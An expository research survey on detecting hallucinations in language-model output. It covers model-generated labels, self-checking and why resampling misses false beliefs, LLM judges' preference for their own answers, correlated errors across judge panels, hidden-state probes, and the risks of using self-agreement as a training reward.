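Labels from language models are cheaper than human labels. PsiloQA's GPT-4o labels cost less than a fifth of the estimated price of human labels for a much smaller set of answers, and paying people to mark 49,000 mathematical solutions several times each would be too expensive. Models can also label the same text repeatedly, and averaging their labels reduces random mistakes. If three labellers each mislabel 10% of tokens, independently, their majority vote mislabels only 2.8%. This may explain why TokenHD's detectors outscored three of the four critic models whose labels they were trained on.

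People also rated the labels highly. Min and colleagues asked annotators to score a sample of the gold labels from 1 to 5, based on whether the marked text contained errors and whether the marks covered the major ones. The average was 4.63 for mathematics and science and 4.55 for code. However, the annotators were checking existing marks, which makes it easy to accept a plausible mark and overlook an unmarked error. They also had help from Gemini-3.1-Pro, which may make the same mistakes as the labelling models. A rating of 4.6 out of 5 can't be converted into a share of wrong labels, so it is much less informative than a kappa between two people who worked separately.

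The main objection to averaging labels is that it can't remove mistakes the labellers share. Suppose three labellers are each wrong about 10% of tokens, and all make the same mistake on 4% of tokens. Adding more labellers of the same kind would never bring the error rate below 4%. A test built on their labels also hides the problem, because a detector that repeats the shared mistakes is marked correct, while one that catches a hallucination they all missed loses precision. The labels may be adequate for ranking detectors that are much weaker than the labellers. They become less useful as detectors approach the labellers' accuracy, and they can't show that a detector has surpassed it.

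Mathematics is one way to expose shared mistakes, since a solution with a wrong final answer must contain an error somewhere. If GPT-5 and o3 mark nothing in such a solution, they have missed an error. The share of wrong solutions they leave unmarked would therefore put a lower limit on how often they fail. But Min and colleagues' test leaves out these solutions, whose labels are certainly wrong, because its first half requires a marked error and its second half requires a correct final answer.

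Ordinary prose has no final answer to check, so a person has to read it. Valjakka and colleagues recommend comparing automatic labels with a small set of human labels before treating them as gold labels, and checking that the human labelers applied the criterion the benchmark is meant to test. In their experiment, one person's labels for 900 answers were enough to show that GPT-5.4's labels could be nearly useless or almost as good as a person's, depending on the prompt.

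## Models judging their own errors

It is convenient to have the model that wrote an answer check it too, since this needs no second model and only a short prompt. Suppose a company was founded in 1978 and a model writes, "The company was founded in 1987." When the model checks this sentence, four things can go wrong:

- It notices the error but ties the mark to the wrong place, which is a location error.
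- It lacks the knowledge that would expose the error. If it learned the wrong year in training, 1987 looks right on the second reading too.
- It favours its own text and accepts a sentence that it would have flagged in another model's answer.
- It applies the wrong criterion, for example by flagging a true detail because the source doesn't mention it.

Any prompted judge can put marks in the wrong place or apply the wrong criterion, whoever wrote the text. A wrong criterion caused most of GPT-5.4's false alarms in the experiment by Valjakka and colleagues. Any judge can also lack the knowledge to spot an error, but a model that checks its own text has the same gap in knowledge that caused the error, and a closely related model probably shares it. Only self-judgement can be biased by a model's preference for its own text, although that preference may extend to text by related models.

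### Why asking again misses false beliefs

Models sample their answers, so a model can answer the same question correctly once and incorrectly the next time. In this section, a slip is a wrong answer that a model gives only occasionally, and a false belief is one that it gives nearly every time.

An example with invented numbers shows the difference. A model answers 1,000 questions, each with two plausible answers. On 900 questions, it gives the right answer 90% of the time. On the other 100, it has learned the wrong answer and gives the right one 5% of the time. On average, its first answers contain 90 slips from the first group and 95 false beliefs from the second. To check these answers, a program asks the model each question again and flags the first answer if the second differs.

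| Check | Slips caught (of 90) | False beliefs caught (of 95) | Right answers flagged (of 815) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask once more | 81 | 5 | 86 |
| Ask five more times and take the majority | 89 | 0 | 12 |

Asking more often removes most of the false alarms, but the program then flags none of the false beliefs. It catches fewer than half of the 185 errors, and asking even more often can't raise that share.

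*Mixture-of-Expert Blocks Contain Strong Hallucination Detection Signals* (Fonseca, Rodrigues and Romano, 2026) tests four methods that compare an answer with five further samples from the same model. It measures them by AUROC, the probability that a method rates a randomly chosen hallucinated answer higher than a randomly chosen clean one, so guessing gives 0.5. Averaged over five sets of questions, the methods' AUROC ranged from 0.58 to 0.87 on OLMoE, a small model from 2024, but only from 0.48 to 0.71 on the newer and larger Gemma 4. The paper notes that these methods register little uncertainty when a model repeats an error from its training data or a retrieved document. The lower results on Gemma would make sense if more of its errors were false beliefs, though the experiment doesn't test this.

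In practice, a self-check usually means showing the model its answer and asking whether the answer is correct. If the model reasons first, it may produce a related fact that contradicts the answer, so the check can do better than plain repetition.

### Detecting errors planted on request

Kadotani, Nishida and Nishida (2025), in *Can LLMs Detect Their Own Hallucinations?*, measured how much reasoning helps. The models are GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 3.1 70B, all now outdated. Each model produced its own test sentences from 26,803 sentences that express known facts, such as a musician's birthplace (Llama used a smaller sample):

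1. The model paraphrases a sentence and has to keep a keyword. One result is "Paul Mounsey released NahooToo as his second album as a musician from Scotland."
2. The model rewrites the paraphrase so that it is false but seems true, changing only the keyword. Scotland becomes Ireland.
3. In a separate prompt with ten worked examples, the model reads one of the two sentences and answers yes or no to the question of whether it contains misinformation. In a second version, it first goes through the sentence piece by piece.

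A manual check of 100 sentences labeled true and 100 labeled false, all from GPT-3.5, found that 99% of the labels in each group were correct.

| Model (%) | Recall, direct answer | Recall, reasoning first | Precision, direct answer | Precision, reasoning first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 21.9 | 58.2 | 85.1 | 83.8 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 23.3 | 58.4 | 86.8 | 84.9 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 52.4 | 68.5 | 84.8 | 89.2 |

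Without reasoning, the two GPT models accepted more than three quarters of the false sentences they had written. Reasoning more than doubled their recall, but it also led them to flag more true sentences as false. Since half of the sentences are false, the table implies that GPT-3.5's false alarms rose from about 4% of true sentences to 11%, a small increase compared with its 36-point gain in recall.

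Recall depended heavily on the topic. With reasoning, GPT-3.5 found more than 80% of the false sentences in areas such as geography and companies, but less than 40% of those about people and entertainment. Recall was also higher for subjects whose Wikipedia pages get more views, with a rank correlation of 0.57 across 20 groups of sentences. Training data usually contains more text about popular subjects, so this fits the explanation that missing knowledge limits self-checking.

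But the test may be easier than finding real hallucinations. The model had the true sentence in its context when it planted the error, and it had often learned the correct fact anyway. A model that hallucinates Mounsey's birthplace may do so because it hasn't learned where he is from. Kadotani and colleagues tried to show that the planted errors resemble natural ones by deleting the false keyword and having the model fill the gap. It chose the same wrong word 3.17% of the time, against about 0.8% by chance. They take this as evidence that the planted errors are realistic, but the model didn't reproduce about 97% of them. Recall would therefore probably be lower than 58% for falsehoods that the model has learned as facts.

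### What evidence adds

If missing knowledge is the main obstacle, giving the judge a source should help most where the model doesn't know the facts. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) offers some evidence for this from Llama-3.1-8B's answers to questions about scientists. Two methods that resample the model's answers had AUROCs of 0.53 and 0.58, and the best detector that reads the model's internal state reached 0.66. MiniCheck, the small fact-checking classifier, scored 0.81 when given the scientists' full profiles.

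On questions where separate tests had shown that Llama knew the relevant facts, MiniCheck lost its advantage, scoring 0.72 against 0.73 for the best internal detector. This would be expected if the profiles mainly supply facts that Llama lacks. However, MiniCheck is a different model and also has the profiles as evidence, so the comparison changes two things at once. A cleaner test would have Llama judge its own answers with and without the profiles.

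The earlier fact-checking test of Claude Opus 4.8 did keep the same judge throughout, although the claims weren't its own. Correct evidence helped a little, but poor search results hurt far more, so evidence is worth adding to a self-check only if it is relevant.

### Preference for one's own text

A model could also know enough to spot an error but accept it because the text is its own. In an early experiment on this, *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 summarize 2,000 news articles. Each model then chose the better summary in pairs made up of one of its own and one by another model or a person. The models often changed their choice when the order of the summaries was reversed (GPT-4 in 25% of pairs and Llama 2 in 89%), so the experiment averages their confidence over both orders.

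Two models judged the same pairs of summaries, with one summary from each model in every pair. Their average confidence in their own summaries added up to more than 1, so at least one model overrated its own. This holds even though nobody had measured which summaries were better.

The models could also partly recognize their own writing. GPT-4 identified its own summary with 73.5% accuracy. Panickssery and colleagues then fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to recognize their own summaries, which raised accuracy above 90%. The models that recognized their text better also preferred it more. When the researchers swapped the labels on the summaries, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 switched to the summary labelled as theirs on one of the two news datasets, but the labels made no clear difference on the other. The results suggest but don't prove that recognition contributes to the preference.

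Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, repeated the test with much newer models. Eight models each answered 620 questions that doctors had asked during their work. Each model then ranked all eight answers to every question without seeing who had written them. For each answer, the bias is

(average rank from the seven other judges) − (rank from the model that wrote it).

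A rank of 1 is best, so a positive bias means that the model ranked its own answer better than the other judges did. All judges rank the same answer, so a model doesn't count as biased just because it writes good answers. The average ranks below are derived from the biases and from how often each judge ranked its own answer above a competitor's.

| Judge | Average rank it gave its own answers | Average rank from the other seven | Bias |
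|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1.7 | 4.7 | 2.94 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 1.4 | 3.7 | 2.22 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 2.8 | 4.1 | 1.24 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 0.97 |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 5.9 | 6.6 | 0.73 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.0 | 4.7 | 0.68 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3.8 | 4.5 | 0.65 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 6.7 | 7.0 | 0.32 |

The average bias is 1.22 places. Claude Opus 5 ranked its own answers first almost every time. Its bias looks moderate because the other judges already ranked those answers second on average, which left little room for a larger bias. Because ranks are relative, a judge that moves its own answer up by about one place also pushes each of the other seven down by about a seventh of a place, and this accounts for roughly 0.15 of the 1.22.

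The judges showed this bias in the main test without being told who wrote each answer, so hiding the names doesn't remove it. When Ansari and colleagues showed the names for 200 questions, the bias fell slightly, from 1.24 to 1.15. Removing the scoring criteria from the prompt left it at 1.26. The judges may be responding to familiar wording, structure or ideas about what a good answer contains. In simulated conversations with patients, the bias was about half as large.

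The choice of score can hide a model's preference for its own answers. On a scale from 0 to 5, GPT-5.6 Terra scored its own answers 0.75 points lower than the other judges did. It still ranked them above 94% of competing answers, because it graded the other answers even more strictly.

### When the preference is justified

A model that prefers its own answer may be right. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* using mathematics, multiple-choice questions and programming, where a program can check the answers. Eleven open-weight models compared their own answers with those of seven other models. Models that were better at a task also tended to judge its answers more accurately, with correlations between 0.71 and 0.90. When exactly one of two mathematical answers was correct and Qwen2.5-72B preferred its own, it was right 97% of the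 time.

The same model still chose its own answer in 86% of the mathematics cases and 73% of the multiple-choice cases where that answer was wrong and the other was right. This result is compatible with the earlier one because a strong model is rarely the one that is wrong. Suppose its own answer is correct in 95 of 100 disagreements, and it chooses its own answer in 93 of those 95 cases and in 4 of the other 5. Its preference is then justified in 93 of 97 cases, or 96%, but it misses 80% of its own errors, which are the cases that matter for hallucination detection.

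Even the 86% needn't come from favouring its own text. A model that got a question wrong will often find it hard to recognize the right answer, whoever wrote the alternatives. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, separated the two explanations by replacing the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. Self-preference is then

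(probability of choosing its own wrong answer) − (probability of choosing the other model's wrong answer),

with the same better answer as the alternative in both cases. They reran four earlier studies in this way, with 37,448 comparisons. On average, the control accounted for 89.6% of the apparent self-preference and left 10.4%.

In the rerun of the news summaries, GPT-4 was less likely to choose its own inferior summary than another model's, by 18 points on one dataset and 23 on the other. This casts doubt on the original finding, though GPT-5, not people, decided which summaries were inferior. More of the effect remained in larger models. On the multiple-choice questions, Qwen2.5-72B had a 62% probability of choosing its own wrong answer, and 19 points of that remained after the control.

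*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion with newer models. Without controls, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Kimi K2.6 rated their own text significantly higher than other text, while Grok 4.3 and a small Qwen model rated their own lower. The apparent self-preference disappeared once the experiment controlled for other differences.

It is unclear how much of the bias that Ansari and colleagues found would remain under such a control. Their measure compares different judges on the same answer, so it can't distinguish a judge that favours its own text from one with unusual but defensible standards that its own answers naturally meet. Doctors' ratings could help settle this, but the doctors haven't finished reviewing the answers.

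These experiments all compare or score whole answers, so none of them measures whether a model leaves more hallucinated words unmarked in its own text than in another model's. In labelling those words, missing knowledge is probably the bigger problem, and a model's preference for its own text adds a smaller error that varies between models.

### Using another model as the judge

Using a different model as the judge should remove most of a model's preference for its own text, but it makes up for missing knowledge only if the new judge knows things the first model doesn't. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer on multiple-choice questions that both got wrong. On one leaderboard of 71 models, each question had three wrong options, so pairs choosing among them at random would agree a third of the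 time. The actual average was 60%. On another leaderboard of 349 models, pairs agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% expected by chance. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did pairs of more accurate models, even from different companies.

Shared errors matter because a judge without evidence tends to accept an answer that matches its own. Suppose a judge would also fail half of the questions that another model gets wrong. If it gave the same wrong answer to 60% of those, it would accept 30% of the other model's wrong answers, compared with 17% if it chose its own wrong answers at random. Consistent with this, Kim and colleagues found that judges overestimated the accuracy of weaker models, especially those from the judge's own company. The overlap is greatest when a model judges its own answers, because where it has learned something false, it gives the same answer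 nearly every time.

A panel of judges has the same weakness. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had several models choose the better of two responses and measured the correlation ρ between their errors. They estimate that n judges carry as much information as

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. Their main panel consisted of five open-weight models with two prompts each. Its average correlation was 0.21, so the ten judges were worth about 3.5. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were right 91–93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three were worth only 1.4.

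Part of that 0.56 could come from wrong gold labels, because good judges all appear wrong on the same mislabelled examples. If 4% of the labels were wrong and each judge independently made mistakes on 4% of the examples, each judge would appear wrong about 8% of the time, and the correlation would be about 0.46 even though the judges' real mistakes were independent. Hossain and colleagues flipped up to 10% of the labels at random and found little change, but only for the weaker panel, whose members are wrong on more than a third of the examples anyway.

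The strong models' errors had a correlation of only 0.07 with those of the open-weight models, so combining the two groups adds independent information. However, the combined panel's majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, slightly less than the 93.3% for the three strong models alone. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) tested models built specifically for making judgements as a source of second opinions. Chat models repeated nearly all of the confident errors of one such model, so using a different kind of judge doesn't guarantee different errors.

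### Token labels from hidden states

A model's internal vectors may contain information about a hallucination that doesn't appear in its written verdict. A hidden-state probe is a small classifier that reads these vectors. Gupta and Buscaldi (2026), in *External Observers May See More Clearly*, use probes to label tokens in four steps:

1. A language model reads the question and the finished answer in a single pass, without writing anything.
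2. A program saves the vectors that ten parts of the model compute for each token, and joins them into one long vector per token.
3. The probe turns each long vector into scores for three labels: the token begins a hallucination, continues one or lies outside.
4. In some versions, a further component picks the best sequence of labels and rules out impossible ones, such as a continuation without a beginning.

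Like any token classifier, the probe can't make location errors, but it needs training on labelled hallucinations. It also needs access to the model's internal vectors, so users of closed commercial models can't build one.

The model in the first step doesn't have to be the one that wrote the answer, because any language model can compute its own vectors for the text. Gupta and Buscaldi used this to test whether a model's own vectors are more informative about its errors than another model's. They took answers from Mistral-7B, with RAGTruth's human labels, and used the much smaller SmolLM2-1.7B as the other model. The scores are average precision for finding the first token of each hallucination, and random guessing would score 0.005.

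| Type of probe | Mistral reads its own answer | SmolLM2 reads Mistral's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Each token separately | 0.172 | 0.130 |
| Recurrent network | 0.205 | 0.193 |
| Recurrent network, valid sequences only | 0.172 | 0.227 |
| The same with attention | 0.221 | 0.242 |
| BERT, valid sequences only | 0.043 | 0.079 |

The outside reader did better with three of the five probes, including the best one. But the test contains only 57 first tokens, and each score comes from a single training run, so a gap of 0.02 means very little. The result is more useful as evidence that a model gains no large advantage from reading its own vectors. All the scores are also far too low for reliable labeling.

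First tokens are rare but relatively easy to tell apart from correct text. Snel and Oh (2025), in *First Hallucination Tokens Are Different from Conditional Ones*, studied four older models on RAGTruth with a simpler signal, the entropy

H = −Σ p log p,

where p is the probability the model gives each possible next token. Entropy is high when many tokens seem plausible. Its AUROC was close to 0.8 for the first token of a hallucination but only slightly above 0.5 for later ones. Once a model has written a wrong first name, for example, the surname may follow with near certainty. Uncertainty can therefore help find where a hallucination starts, but it says little about where it ends.

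Combining many internal signals works better. Fonseca and colleagues built a detector for models that route each token through a few of many small networks, using signals such as how uncertain the routing is. On Gemma 4, its AUROC was 0.75 for tokens and 0.91 for whole answers, compared with 0.54 and 0.60 for entropy. A prompted judge, GLM-5.1, provided the labels and could compare answers with reference evidence in the training data. The detector learned to predict the judge's labels without seeing that evidence. Its token scores can't show whether the judge marked the right tokens.

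### What each use can bear

Even at the same accuracy, self-checking is more useful for some purposes than others. If 100 of 1,000 sentences were false, GPT-3.5's results with reasoning imply that it would flag 58 of the false sentences and about 101 of the 900 true ones. Those results are old and probably too optimistic for false beliefs.

Screening answers this way lowers the error rate from 10% to 5%, with 42 false sentences among the 841 that pass. That may be good enough for a low-stakes application, but the remaining errors are likely to be the model's most confident ones. Adding a relevant source or a judge from another company should help more than asking the same model again.

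The model's flags are better used to choose sentences for human review. A reviewer who reads the 159 flagged sentences finds 58 errors, compared with about 16 in the same number of random sentences. A false alarm wastes only the time it takes to check a sentence. The reviewer should also read a random sample of unflagged sentences, since otherwise nobody would notice the kinds of error the model always misses.

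Automatic correction is riskier because nobody checks the false alarms. The model would rewrite 101 true sentences along with the 58 false ones. If it fixed half of the false sentences and damaged a third of the true ones, the text would have more errors than before. The model also has to supply the right fact, which it lacks when the error comes from a false belief. None of these self-judgement experiments measured corrections, so the real rates could be better or worse. But without a source to copy the correct fact from, it seems safer to suggest changes than to make them.

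Agreement between a model's own answers is riskiest when used as a training reward. Suppose that the model from the first calculation gets a reward whenever its answer matches a second answer of its own. On the 900 questions that it mostly gets right, training pushes it towards always giving the right answer. On the other 100, the wrong answer gets the reward 95% of the time, so training pushes it towards always giving the wrong one. If training continued until the model always gave the same answer to each question, accuracy would rise from 81.5% to 90%, but asking again would no longer catch any of the remaining 100 errors.

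Using a panel of models to provide the reward would weaken this effect only to the extent that their errors differ. The detectors trained with reinforcement learning on RAGTruth avoided the problem because their reward came from human labels. Where labelling everything is too expensive, Hossain and colleagues suggest using a small set of trusted examples to measure the judges' accuracy and find the mistakes they share. If the judges provide the reward, it would make sense to repeat that check during training, since the model keeps shifting toward outputs they score highly.
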